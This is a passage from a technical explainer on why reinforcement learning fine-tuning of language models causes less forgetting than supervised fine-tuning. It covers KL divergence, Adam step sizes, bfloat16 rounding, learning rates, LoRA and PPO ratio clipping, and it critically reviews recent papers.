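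This explanation has serious problems. Lai and colleagues write that high variance dampens updates on uncertain prompts, but in their formula high variance makes the update larger. The formula also assumes the advantage is the reward minus a baseline. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the advantages a variance of 1 whenever the rewards differ and cancels the factor that was supposed to protect the model. There was also little forgetting in the experiments with REINFORCE, without any such scaling. The abstract of the version presented at ICML 2026 no longer mentions reward variance and instead credits a "selective update mechanism".

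The evidence for on-policy data is better, but one result from Chen and colleagues complicates it. In their Self-SFT method, the starting model answers each prompt five times, and SFT then trains it on all its correct answers. In the four-answer example, this is exactly the reweighting that stays closest to the starting model, so by the theory the model should forget very little, but it forgot heavily. Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after Self-SFT on MMLU, compared with 0.3 after GRPO.

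The likely reason is that five fixed samples represent a distribution poorly. Repeated training on the same few texts teaches the model those exact texts and moves it much further than the reweighting would require. The measured KL supports this explanation, since it was 39.3 for the Self-SFT model and 4.1 for the GRPO model. GRPO keeps drawing new samples, so it stops reinforcing an answer once the policy succeeds every time. The training answers therefore have to come from the model and be resampled as it changes.

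Lowering the learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ reduced the heavy forgetting in Self-SFT, but Self-SFT then fell short of the strong target performance it had reached at the higher rate, even with ten passes through the data instead of two. Chen and colleagues had more success when they generated a new set of answers at the start of each pass. SFT on Qwen models then reached roughly the same accuracy as SFT on the larger model's answers, or better, with mild forgetting or none.

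### When reinforcement learning should forget

Many researchers had expected reinforcement learning to cause more forgetting than SFT, not less. SFT minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$, where $\pi^*$ is the ideal policy for the task. This heavily penalizes the model for missing anything $\pi^*$ does, so the model spreads its probability to cover all of it. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, which allows the model to settle on one part of $\pi^*$ and ignore the rest, so it seems more likely to abandon old behavior.

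Chen and colleagues used a toy model to find out when that intuition fails. They represented the ideal policy as two bell curves on a line, one centered at −3 for old knowledge and one at 3.5 for the new task. The intuition held when the policy being trained was a single bell curve that started near the old peak, because a single curve has to move away from the old peak to reach the new one. By the time its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9 (on a scale from 0 to 1), its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 under the SFT objective and 0.70 under the reinforcement-learning objective.

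They then gave the policy two peaks, one near the old knowledge and a smaller one at 0.5, partway to the new task. Reinforcement learning moved the smaller peak to its target and left the old one almost unchanged. SFT moved probability out of the old peak to cover the new region, reducing overlap with the old peak by 0.12. At a lower learning rate, SFT failed to reach the new peak, much as Self-SFT did in the language models.

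The protection weakened as the new task moved further away. When Chen and colleagues increased the distance the smaller peak had to travel from 3 units, as in the main simulation, to between 4 and 6, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting too. If language models behave similarly, their experiments showed almost no forgetting partly because the starting model could already do the tasks some of the time. An agent that must learn an unfamiliar interface or command language might forget more.

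*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves related results for the two-peak model. Let $w$ be the share of probability the policy gives to old behavior. If the peaks don't overlap and SFT uses only new data, the loss contains the term $\log\frac{1}{1-w}$, which is 1.39 at $w = 0.75$ and zero at $w = 0$. Training therefore drives the old share to zero, even if the model represents the old behavior perfectly. Mixing old examples into the data prevents this, and the policy ends up with the same share of old behavior as the data.

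For reinforcement learning, they show that the ideal policy keeps the correct share of old behavior. The pressure that could distort an already correct old peak shrinks roughly in proportion to $e^{-\delta^2/8}$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. That factor is 0.14 at $\delta = 4$ and 0.0003 at $\delta = 8$.

However, the reinforcement-learning result assumes that the target distribution already includes the old behavior. In practice, a KL penalty would put it there, so the theory does little to explain why GRPO caused so little forgetting in experiments without a penalty. The theory also leaves out prompts. Its two-peak model uses a single probability distribution for everything, whereas a language model can learn to answer number puzzles in one way and translation requests in another.

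### The dispute over KL divergence

Chen and colleagues also tested the KL rule directly, using Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B on their three targets. In all six combinations of model and target, GRPO had both the lowest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ and the least forgetting, as the rule implies. But across all models, methods and targets, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52.

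Part of that weakness may come from pooling different tasks. On Countdown, Llama had a KL divergence of 70.6 after GRPO and no forgetting, while on MMLU, Qwen had a KL divergence of 3.0 after Self-SFT and lost 14 points. Shenfeld and colleagues did not claim that one curve would fit every task and model.

Comparing runs within each task is fairer, but the rule does badly there too. Chen and colleagues ran two kinds of SFT for each combination, one on the model's own answers and one on the larger model's. In four of the six combinations, the version with the lower KL divergence forgot more. They estimated each KL value from only 100 examples, so some of these reversals could be noise. Even so, KL divergence separated GRPO from SFT much more reliably than it ranked one SFT run against another.

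*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) studies a harder case for on-policy training, in which the model must learn facts from new documents. Documents don't come with a reward, so reinforcement learning is hard to apply. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's scores by nearly 15 points on instruction following and more than 25 on mathematics. Fine-tuning on on-policy data lowered them about as much, as did adding KL regularization.

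This is evidence against two popular remedies more than against the rule itself. Adding a KL term to the loss doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence after training. And when a model rewrites a document about facts it doesn't know, only the wording comes from the model. The method that worked best in these tests was itself based on KL divergence. It trains the model to predict a sentence without the preceding text, matching the predictions of a frozen copy that sees that text, and it kept both drops under 5 points.

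They also found that the abilities a model had gained most recently were the most easily lost. The more a benchmark score had improved between pretraining and the finished chat model, the more it fell under ordinary fine-tuning, with a correlation of about 0.9. Instruction following, mathematics and coding declined most, while general knowledge barely changed.

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) offer an alternative to KL divergence. They identified the attention heads (units that move information between positions in a text) that Qwen 2.5 3B used to answer chemistry questions. After training on such questions, the model trained with reinforcement learning still used about 68% of these heads, while the model trained with SFT used 52%. The reinforcement-learning model also kept more of its earlier abilities, although its KL divergence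 from the starting model was larger.

That last result doesn't necessarily contradict the KL rule, because they measured KL divergence on the retention benchmarks, and the rule concerns prompts from the new task. They also started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, so it may have repaired damage as well as avoided it. Because they identified the heads using chemistry questions, the overlap doesn't directly show whether the circuits for other abilities survived. They tested only one 3-billion-parameter model, so their explanation is promising but still tentative.

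### How much of this applies to PPO

None of the comparisons above between reinforcement learning and SFT used PPO. Jin and colleagues used PPO in their card-game experiment, but they applied it after SFT, so the two methods did not start from the same model.

PPO trains the policy on its own outputs, which is the feature with the best evidence for limiting forgetting. By the last update on each batch, the data are slightly out of date, but this is probably harmless. Chen and colleagues found little forgetting even when the model generated new answers only at the start of each pass through the whole dataset.

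The effect of PPO's value model is less certain, because neither GRPO nor REINFORCE has one. If the value model shares weights with the policy, its errors also change those weights, and the argument about on-policy data doesn't apply to the size of those changes. The GRPO results are therefore a reasonable guide to PPO with a separate value model, but a weaker guide when the two share a network.

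## Low learning rates

PPO runs on language models commonly use a policy learning rate near 10⁻⁶, often a tenth or less of the rate used for SFT. The rates given earlier from Zheng and colleagues and Lai and colleagues follow this pattern. Some runs use much higher rates. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models with PPO at 1.41 × 10⁻⁵, the default in the software library they used.

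Practitioners use low learning rates mainly to keep training stable, because a few overly large steps can make reinforcement learning break down. Low rates may also limit forgetting, but the evidence for that comes mostly from supervised training.

### How far one step moves a weight

Under the simple update rule, which adds the learning rate times the gradient, a gradient ten times larger moves a weight ten times further. Most language-model training instead uses Adam, an optimizer that removes most of this dependence. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients $g$ and a slower running average $v$ of their squares, then divides one by the square root of the other:

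$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2, \qquad \Delta w_t = \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \kappa}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\kappa$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The hats indicate a correction for both averages starting at zero. The usual defaults are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$.

If a weight's gradient is the same at every step, $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ have the same magnitude, and the weight moves by $\alpha$ whether the gradient is 0.001 or 1. Multiplying every reward by ten therefore barely changes the step size. If the gradient keeps changing sign, $\hat m$ shrinks while $\sqrt{\hat v}$ does not, and the weight moves by less than $\alpha$.

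A step can exceed $\alpha$ when large gradients suddenly follow small ones, because $v$ reacts more slowly than $m$. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) proves that a step can never exceed $10\alpha$ at the default settings, or $1.41\alpha$ at $\beta_2 = 0.95$, which many language-model developers use. An artificial sequence of 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by large ones produced a step of only $6.57\alpha$ at the defaults. In ordinary training, $\alpha$ is a good estimate of the largest step a weight will usually take.

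At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a thousand steps move a weight by about 0.001 if they all go in the same direction, and by less if they partly cancel. In the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky measured, the median weight magnitude ranged from 0.010 to 0.018, so a change of 0.001 is roughly 6% to 10% of a typical weight.

Small weight changes can have a large combined effect when they are coordinated. Suppose a unit adds up 2,048 inputs of size about 1, each multiplied by a weight of about 0.02. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 0.9. Moving every weight by 0.001 in the direction that raises the total adds about 2, which is more than the original total. A low learning rate slows this process, but a long run can still change the model's behavior a great deal.

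Many training programs also use gradient clipping, which shrinks a batch's gradient if its overall size exceeds a limit. This is separate from PPO's clipping of the probability ratio. Adam cancels any shrinkage that applies equally to every batch, so gradient clipping mainly stops one unusual batch from dominating Adam's running averages and can't replace a low learning rate.

### Why noisy advantages make large steps risky

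In SFT, the example answer specifies the correct next token at every position, whereas PPO learns from estimated advantages, which depend partly on luck. Suppose the agent in the text game wins 30% of the time from the hall, and the value model correctly predicts 0.3. The command *look* changes nothing, so its true advantage is zero. But with $\lambda = 1$, its estimated advantage is 0.7 in a game the agent goes on to win and −0.3 in a game it loses. If the agent tries *look* in ten games of a batch, the average of the ten estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.14. A useful command that raised the chance of winning from 30% to 40% would have a true advantage of only 0.1, so its average estimate in a single batch could easily be lower than that of *look*.

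Adam doesn't remove this noise, and a weight with a mostly random gradient still moves. Suppose a weight's average gradient is a tenth of the gradient's standard deviation. At learning rate $\alpha$, its useful movement over $N$ steps is about $0.1\alpha N$, while its random movement is about $\alpha\sqrt{N}$. A thousand steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ produce about 0.0001 of useful movement and 0.00003 of random movement. A hundred steps at 10⁻⁵ produce the same useful movement but about three times as much random movement, 0.0001. The random movement doesn't help with the new task and may damage earlier abilities.

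Larger batches also reduce the noise, because the gradient averages over more rollouts. A learning rate that works with 512 rollouts per batch may be too high with 32, so learning rates from two papers are hard to compare without the batch sizes.

A bad step also does more lasting harm in reinforcement learning than in SFT. SFT uses a fixed set of examples, so a later pass through the data can correct the mistake. In PPO, the policy generates its own data. If an unlucky batch makes *take key* very rare, the next batch contains few games in which the agent picks up the key, and so little evidence that it should. Miahi and Belilovsky found a related problem in a distributed system, where the machines generating answers lag behind the one updating the weights, so rollouts come from an outdated policy. They lowered the rate from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ to keep training stable.

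### When a step is too small to store

At very low learning rates, a step can be too small for the computer to record. Training programs often store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that takes half the memory of standard 32-bit numbers. It has only 128 values between one power of two and the next. A weight of 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighboring values are about 0.00012 apart. The computer rounds to the nearest value, so a step must exceed about 0.00006 to change the weight, and a step of 10⁻⁶ is about sixty times too small.

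If the program stores the weight only in bfloat16, rounding erases the step, and even a thousand such steps in the same direction leave the weight unchanged. Many programs avoid this by keeping a master copy of the weights in 32-bit numbers and rounding it to bfloat16 each time the network runs. The master copy accumulates the small steps, and after about sixty in the same direction the rounded weight moves to the next bfloat16 value.

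Bfloat16 values are spaced farther apart at larger magnitudes, so a step is more likely to be rounded away when the weight is large. As a rule of thumb, a single step changes a weight only if the weight's magnitude is below about $256\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ in their main experiments, which puts the threshold at about 0.0008. About 95% to 98% of the weights in their five models were above it. They trained these models on mathematics with GRPO and compared the bfloat16 weights before and after each step. About 99% of the weights were identical, although about 99% had received a non-zero gradient.

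A rate of 10⁻⁶ therefore trains every weight slowly if the program keeps a 32-bit master copy, but without one it trains mainly the smallest weights and leaves most of the others unchanged. Another 16-bit format, FP16, has gaps eight times narrower in this range, though a step of 10⁻⁶ near 0.02 would still be lost to rounding. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) used FP16 for most of its models because earlier work had found it more stable than bfloat16 for reinforcement learning.

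### Does reinforcement learning change only a small subnetwork?

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared publicly released models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed. In the one model trained with PPO, the figure was 80.8%. After supervised fine-tuning, only 6% to 15% of weights were unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may preserve earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning because it updates far fewer weights.

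They also tested whether training only the weights that had changed would be enough. They repeated two training runs from the start, one with direct preference optimization and one with PRIME, an on-policy algorithm, but froze every weight that had not changed the first time. The restricted models scored 1.6 and 2.4 points higher on average than the originals, and more than 90% of their weights matched the originals' weights to within 0.00001.

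Rounding could explain much of this. Miahi and Belilovsky point out that Shenfeld and colleagues found no unchanged weights when they trained entirely in 32-bit numbers. On this view, training computes an update for nearly every weight, but most updates are too small to change the value stored in bfloat16. The freezing experiment can't rule this out, because a weight whose stored value never changes already acts as if it were frozen, so freezing it in a second run should make little difference.

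Rounding may also explain why similar subnetworks appear in different runs. When Mukherjee and colleagues changed only the random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. They see this as a sign of structure in the pretrained model. But rounding is least likely to erase updates to small weights, and two runs from the same model start with the same small weights.

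Their measure counts two weights as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. This hides some real changes in weights smaller than about 0.002, where the gaps between bfloat16 values are narrower than that tolerance. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) corrects for this with a measure that adapts to the gaps. By that measure, reinforcement learning leaves 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, a wider range than before, but SFT still leaves far fewer unchanged, typically 0.6% to 18.8%.

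The two kinds of training do differ, then, at least in the stored weights, but the cause is disputed. Mukherjee and colleagues credit training data close to what the policy would produce, and found that KL penalties and gradient clipping had little effect. Miahi and Belilovsky credit the low learning rates that reinforcement learning needs for stability, combined with rounding. Both could contribute, and comparing released models can't separate their effects, because the developers chose different learning rates as well as different data. A controlled test would run SFT and reinforcement learning at the same learning rate, in the same number format and for the same number of steps.

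For forgetting, the count of changed weights is probably a distraction, since Shenfeld and colleagues found it a poor predictor.

### Sweeps of the learning rate

Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen chat model using PPO with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and with a higher one. At the lower rate, entropy fell more slowly. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, also improved more slowly and reached a lower level, but it fluctuated less.

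The lower rate therefore made training more stable, but accuracy was lower by the end of the run. Accuracy might have caught up with more steps. The faster fall in entropy could cause problems in longer runs, but Lian's comparison doesn't show that it did any harm.

Brown and colleagues varied the learning rate around the default of 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ while training 1-billion-parameter Pythia models to summarize forum posts and to reply helpfully in conversation. They measured the reward on held-out prompts, minus the KL penalty. The default worked well on both tasks. The scores were noisy, but differences between the rates persisted after smoothing.

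That default is much higher than the rates in most PPO runs on larger models. Each run had 75,000 rollouts in batches of 192, with four updates per batch, or about 1,560 updates. If the rate fell steadily to zero over the run, a weight pushed the same way throughout would move by about 0.011, roughly the size of a typical weight in the models that Miahi and Belilovsky measured. Real weights would move less, but the run allowed far more change than a thousand steps at 10⁻⁶. The penalized reward would show if the policy had drifted far from the starting model on these prompts, but not if it had lost arithmetic or coding ability.

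Miahi and Belilovsky also tested a range of learning rates, for GRPO without a KL penalty, and found that rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ destabilized training. This limit can't be universal, because Shenfeld and colleagues obtained good results from GRPO at 10⁻⁵ and above. The highest safe rate probably depends on the model, the batch size, the number of updates per batch and the task, so practitioners have to find it by experiment for each set-up.

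Training at a low learning rate can still produce a large gain. Miahi and Belilovsky's distributed runs at 10⁻⁶ raised accuracy by about 50 percentage points on both mathematics and programming problems. Some of that gain may come from learning the required answer format, which the reward also scored.

None of these three sweeps reports general benchmarks at each rate, so they show which rates learn well and stay stable, but not which forget least. Lian did test the final models. After PPO on the Countdown number puzzle, scores rose on all four benchmarks: from 48.4 to 50.3 on GSM8K, 23.3 to 25.1 on MATH (competition problems), 35.3 to 36.8 on BBH (a mixture of difficult reasoning tasks) and 25.8 to 27.1 on MMLU-Pro. This is evidence that PPO, like GRPO, can train a model on a narrow task without an obvious loss elsewhere. But all four benchmarks test reasoning, which the puzzle also trains,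 and the PPO runs included a KL penalty, so the result doesn't show what the learning rate contributed.

### What supervised training shows about forgetting

The clearest test of how learning rate affects forgetting comes from *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which did not use reinforcement learning. The study trained small models of 6 million parameters on English text until they all predicted it equally well, then fine-tuned them on Spanish at different learning rates. Each run stopped at the same loss (prediction error) on Spanish, so no run could appear to forget less simply because it had learned less.

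Models fine-tuned at lower rates forgot less English. The benefit shrank as the rate fell, and eventually halving the rate doubled the number of steps without further reducing forgetting. The noise calculation above suggests why. At a high rate, random movement makes up a large share of the total change, and lowering the rate removes some of it. Once little random movement is left, the model follows nearly the same path at any lower rate, only more slowly.

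If PPO behaves the same way, cutting the rate from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ might reduce forgetting, while cutting it again to 10⁻⁷ might not help further. The extra steps would also be a bigger drawback than in SFT, because PPO has to generate new rollouts or reuse old ones more often. Because advantages are noisier than example answers, the rate below which there is no further benefit may be lower in PPO than in SFT.

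The model's size and training history mattered too. Marek and colleagues found that small models pretrained on very large amounts of text had little spare capacity, so they lost some English in learning Spanish. Among models that predicted English equally well before fine-tuning, larger ones forgot less. Developers often train small models on far more text per parameter than would make the best use of computing power, because small models cost less to run. If limited capacity explains the forgetting, a small, heavily trained model may be especially prone to it when fine-tuned as an agent, and a low learning rate would not add capacity.

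Pretraining at a higher learning rate also reduced later forgetting, but someone fine-tuning a finished model can't change the pretraining rate. Mixing in text that the starting model had generated allowed fast fine-tuning at a high rate without the usual forgetting.

These results may not carry over fully to PPO. Most of the models had at most 46 million parameters, and learning a new language from text the model didn't generate is the kind of training that causes the most forgetting. On-policy training already prevents much of the loss that a low rate could prevent. Shenfeld and colleagues found little forgetting with GRPO at rates of 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, so a very low rate can't be essential in every set-up. It may matter more when a run is nearly unstable, or when the agent has to learn behavior very unlike what it already does.

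### The value model's learning rate and warm-up

The value model often has a higher learning rate than the policy, about three times as high in the runs by Zheng and colleagues. It has to learn to predict reward, which is a new task for it, and keep up as the policy changes. If it is a separate network, it can also change a lot without directly damaging the policy, and it doesn't need to preserve its own ability to write or translate.

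With Adam, a separate value model needs its own learning rate, because the coefficient $c_1$ on the value loss has almost no effect on the model's updates. Doubling $c_1$ doubles all of the value model's gradients, but Adam's normalization cancels the change.

The coefficient matters much more when the two models share a network, as in the PPO runs of Brown and colleagues, where the value model is an extra output attached to the policy. The gradient for a shared weight is the sum of a policy part and a value part. Adam still moves the weight by about $\alpha$, but the larger part determines the direction. If the value part is ten times larger, the pretrained weights move mostly to improve reward prediction. Lowering $c_1$ gives the policy part more influence over the direction, while lowering the learning rate slows both policy and value learning.

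A new value model can also do harm at the start of training, before its predictions are accurate. Suppose it predicts a reward of 2 in every situation in the text game, where the true reward is 0 or 1. With $\lambda = 1$, every move in a winning game gets an advantage of −1 and every move in a losing game gets −2. PPO then lowers the probability of every command the agent tried, even the winning ones, and shifts probability to alternatives it didn't try, including tokens that make no sense in context.

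Many programs subtract the batch average from the advantages and divide by their standard deviation, which removes a constant error like this one. Brown and colleagues note that the library they used describes this step as important. The step doesn't remove errors that differ between situations. Suppose the new value model predicts 0.9 in the hall, 0.1 once the agent holds the key and 0.8 once the door is unlocked. In a winning game with $\lambda = 0.95$, *take key* gets an advantage of about 0.05, compared with 0.67 from the reasonable value model in the earlier example. With $\lambda = 0$, it gets −0.8, so PPO discourages the move that made winning possible.

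One remedy is to train only the value model on the first few batches and leave the policy frozen until the value model's predictions are reasonable. Another is to initialize the value model from the reward model, which has already learned to score finished answers. Both prevent the policy from moving away from the starting model in response to meaningless advantages. This should help preserve earlier abilities, though none of the sweeps above tested it.

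Learning-rate warm-up raises the rate gradually from near zero. It helps because Adam's averages contain only one gradient at the first step, so $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ are equal in size and every weight moves by the full $\alpha$, however noisy that first batch was. Miahi and Belilovsky raised the rate over the first 20 steps. The share of weights that visibly changed peaked around step 20, when the rate reached its maximum, and then fell as Adam's averages settled. Warm-up makes the early steps smaller, but it can't correct a value model that is still wrong when warm-up ends.

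### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$, the network uses

$$W' = W + s\,BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two narrow matrices and $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. If $W$ has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million weights. With a rank of 32, $B$ has 32 columns and $A$ has 32 rows, so together they contain about 131,000 weights, or 3% as many.

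LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning because, under Adam, the same rate initially moves the combined weights less. $B$ normally starts at zero, so the first step changes each of its entries by about $\alpha$. An entry of $W'$ then changes by the sum of 32 such steps, each multiplied by an entry of $A$. A common way of initializing $A$ gives its entries a typical size of about 0.013 for a matrix of this width. With $s = 1$ and roughly random signs, the sum is about $0.07\alpha$. Full fine-tuning would have changed the same entry by $\alpha$, so at first LoRA needs a rate about fourteen times higher to move the combined weights as far. A LoRA rate of 10⁻⁵ may therefore move them no further than a full fine-tuning rate of 10⁻⁶.

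LoRA is convenient for PPO because switching off the adapter restores the starting model exactly, so the program can compute a KL penalty without storing a second full copy of the model. The policy and the value model can also use separate adapters on the same frozen network, which saves memory and keeps the value model's errors out of the policy's weights. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* used adapters of rank 32 with $s = 1$ and trained on eight answers per question, as GRPO does.

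Freezing the weights doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its abilities while the adapter is active, because the adapter changes the output of every matrix it is attached to, whether the input is a translation request or a game screen. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that full reinforcement learning produces changes of nearly full rank, which a low-rank adapter can't reproduce exactly, although they cite work in which LoRA gave competitive results with much fewer resources.

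In a supervised test, Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text and found that LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. They used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for both methods. LoRA usually needs a higher rate, so this probably limited its learning, but it doesn't so easily explain the extra forgetting. One small model isn't enough to show that LoRA generally forgets more, though the result is a good reason to test an adapter-trained agent on general benchmarks as carefully as any other.

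## Clipping the probability ratio

A low learning rate shrinks every update, whereas clipping removes a sampled token's influence on the gradient only once its probability has moved far enough in the direction its advantage favors. This makes it safer to take several gradient steps on one batch. Clipping does little to limit how far a long run moves the policy from the starting model, and there is hardly any evidence that it prevents forgetting.

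### Why reused samples go stale

Policy-gradient methods estimate the direction of improvement from sampled moves:

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb E}_t\big[\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big]$$

This estimate assumes that the current policy chose the moves. That is true only for the first step on a batch, because every step changes the policy. After that, the batch has too many of the moves that have become less probable and too few of those that have become more probable. Weighting each sample by its probability ratio $\rho_t$ corrects the proportions. If *take key* is now 1.2 times as probable as when the agent played the games, new games would contain about 1.2 times as many examples of it, so each old example gets a weight of 1.2. The quantity to maximize becomes $\hat{\mathbb E}_t[\rho_t \hat A_t]$.

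Reweighting old games can't fully replace playing new ones. The updated policy would reach different situations, and the advantages still describe how the old policy played. The weights can also amplify the effect of lucky results. Suppose the agent in the text game plays 100 games and wins 30. It opens with *wait*, which has a probability of 0.01, in only one game and happens to win. If the value model correctly predicts 0.3 and $\lambda = 1$, that sample has an advantage of 0.7. Raising the probability of *wait* to 0.50 would give the sample a weight of 50, and the weighted average would predict a win rate of about 65%, although waiting achieves nothing. One gradient step moves the policy only slightly toward this false optimum, but many steps on the same batch could move it much further.

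An earlier algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), maximizes the same weighted objective but caps the KL divergence between the policies before and after the batch. Enforcing that cap requires a more complicated optimizer. Schulman and colleagues changed the objective instead, to get similar reliability from ordinary gradient steps.

### When the gradient vanishes

With a clip range of 0.2, each sample contributes

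$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

to the policy term. Its effect on the sampled token depends on the sign of the advantage and on the ratio:

| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | raises the probability | raises the probability | no effect |
| Negative advantage | no effect | lowers the probability | lowers the probability |

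When the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2, the sample contributes $\rho_t \hat A_t$ and clipping doesn't affect its gradient. If the advantage is positive and the ratio rises above 1.2, the contribution stays at $1.2\hat A_t$, so its gradient is zero. If the advantage is negative and the ratio falls below 0.8, the contribution stays at $0.8\hat A_t$, and its gradient is also zero.

The ratio can also leave the band in the wrong direction, for instance when updates from other samples have made a good move less probable. The minimum then selects the unclipped term, so the gradient still pushes the probability back. Without the minimum, clipping would remove the gradient on both sides of the band, so the sample could no longer help correct the mistake.

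A sample affects the other tokens too, because the probabilities must sum to one. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, derive the gradient for each token's logit. It is approximately $\rho_t(1-p)\hat A_t$ for the sampled token, whose current probability is $p$, and approximately $-\rho_t\,q\,\hat A_t$ for any other token, whose probability is $q$. When clipping takes effect, both gradients become zero, so a sample with a positive advantage stops raising its own token's logit and lowering the others.

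An upper ratio limit of 1.2 restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. A token with a probability of 0.01 loses its upward push at 0.012, a gain of only 0.002. A token at 0.90 would lose it at 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore never removes the upward push on a token that starts above 0.83, although the push weakens as $1-p$ shrinks.

### Change per batch and change over a whole run

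Every ratio resets to 1 with each new batch, so small changes can compound. A token whose probability starts at 0.01 and rises by 20% per batch reaches 0.95 after 25 batches, and one that starts at 0.90 and falls by 20% per batch drops to 0.01 after 20. Probabilities seldom change this steadily in practice, and the agent rarely samples a token at 0.01. But the PPO runs by Brown and colleagues had about 390 batches each, so clipping still allowed almost any change in the policy.

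Even within one batch, a fixed band on the ratio allows very different amounts of change in the policy. When the token's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.012, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is about 0.0002, if we treat all the other tokens as a single alternative. In the twenty-fifth batch, the probability rises from 0.795 to 0.954 and the KL divergence is about 0.16, roughly 900 times as large.

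The clipped objective includes a ratio only for the sampled token. If the policy lowers that token's probability from 0.90 to 0.75, the ratio is 0.83, which is within the clipping range, even though the combined probability of the other tokens has risen from 0.10 to 0.25.

A bigger limitation for preventing forgetting is that PPO computes the ratios only on samples from the new task. When the batch contains only game screens, the policy's response to a translation request could change completely even if every ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2.

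Comparing the policy with $\pi_0$ instead of its previous version would make the band apply to the whole run. Zheng and colleagues tried a variant that seems close to this, fixing the old distribution to that of the starting model. They had expected the outdated comparisons to do serious harm, but training only fluctuated in its later stages. With a KL penalty as well, training was more stable but the final policy was worse. That is unsurprising if the band was narrow, because a useful token that started with probability 0.01 would stop being pushed upward at 0.012 for the rest of the run. Most developers who want to limit total drift use a KL penalty alone.

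### How the ratio can overshoot

On the first gradient step of each batch, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Schulman and colleagues note that the clipped and unclipped objectives are the same to first order at that point. If the learning rate is high, this first step can move some ratios past the limit. With the batch sizes that Zheng and colleagues used, each pass through the data has four updates, and the first is always unclipped.

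Clipping also doesn't stop the weights from moving after a ratio passes the limit. The policy uses the same weights in every situation, so other examples of *take key*, in halls with slightly different descriptions, can keep raising its probability. Adam can also keep moving the weights, because its steps follow a running average of past gradients. If a weight's gradient has been steady and then falls to zero, the next three steps are still about 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 times the previous size. If the gradient stayed at zero, the remaining steps would add up to about nine full steps.

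A clipped sample has zero gradient, so it cannot bring the ratio back. With a positive advantage, this is as true at a ratio of 1.5 as at 1.21. The probability falls again only if something else lowers it, such as samples with negative advantages or a KL penalty. Otherwise the next batch starts from the higher probability.

Many language-model runs split each batch into minibatches and use each minibatch for only one update. A sample's probability ratio then differs from 1 only because updates on earlier minibatches have changed the weights. Clipping therefore mainly removes the gradient from tokens whose probabilities those updates have already moved far enough.

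### Training without clipping

The strongest evidence for clipping comes from small networks. Schulman and colleagues trained simulated robots on seven tasks, three times each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Without clipping or any other restraint, the average score was −0.39, because one robot ended up far worse than random. With clipping, the average was 0.76 at a clipping range of 0.1, 0.82 at 0.2 and 0.70 at 0.3.

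"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" also tests a penalty on the KL divergence between successive policies. In one version, the program halves the penalty's weight when a batch changes the policy much less than intended and doubles it when the batch changes the policy much more. The seven penalty settings scored between 0.62 and 0.74. Having some limit on policy changes therefore mattered much more than which limit was used. The experiment measured stability and learning but not forgetting.

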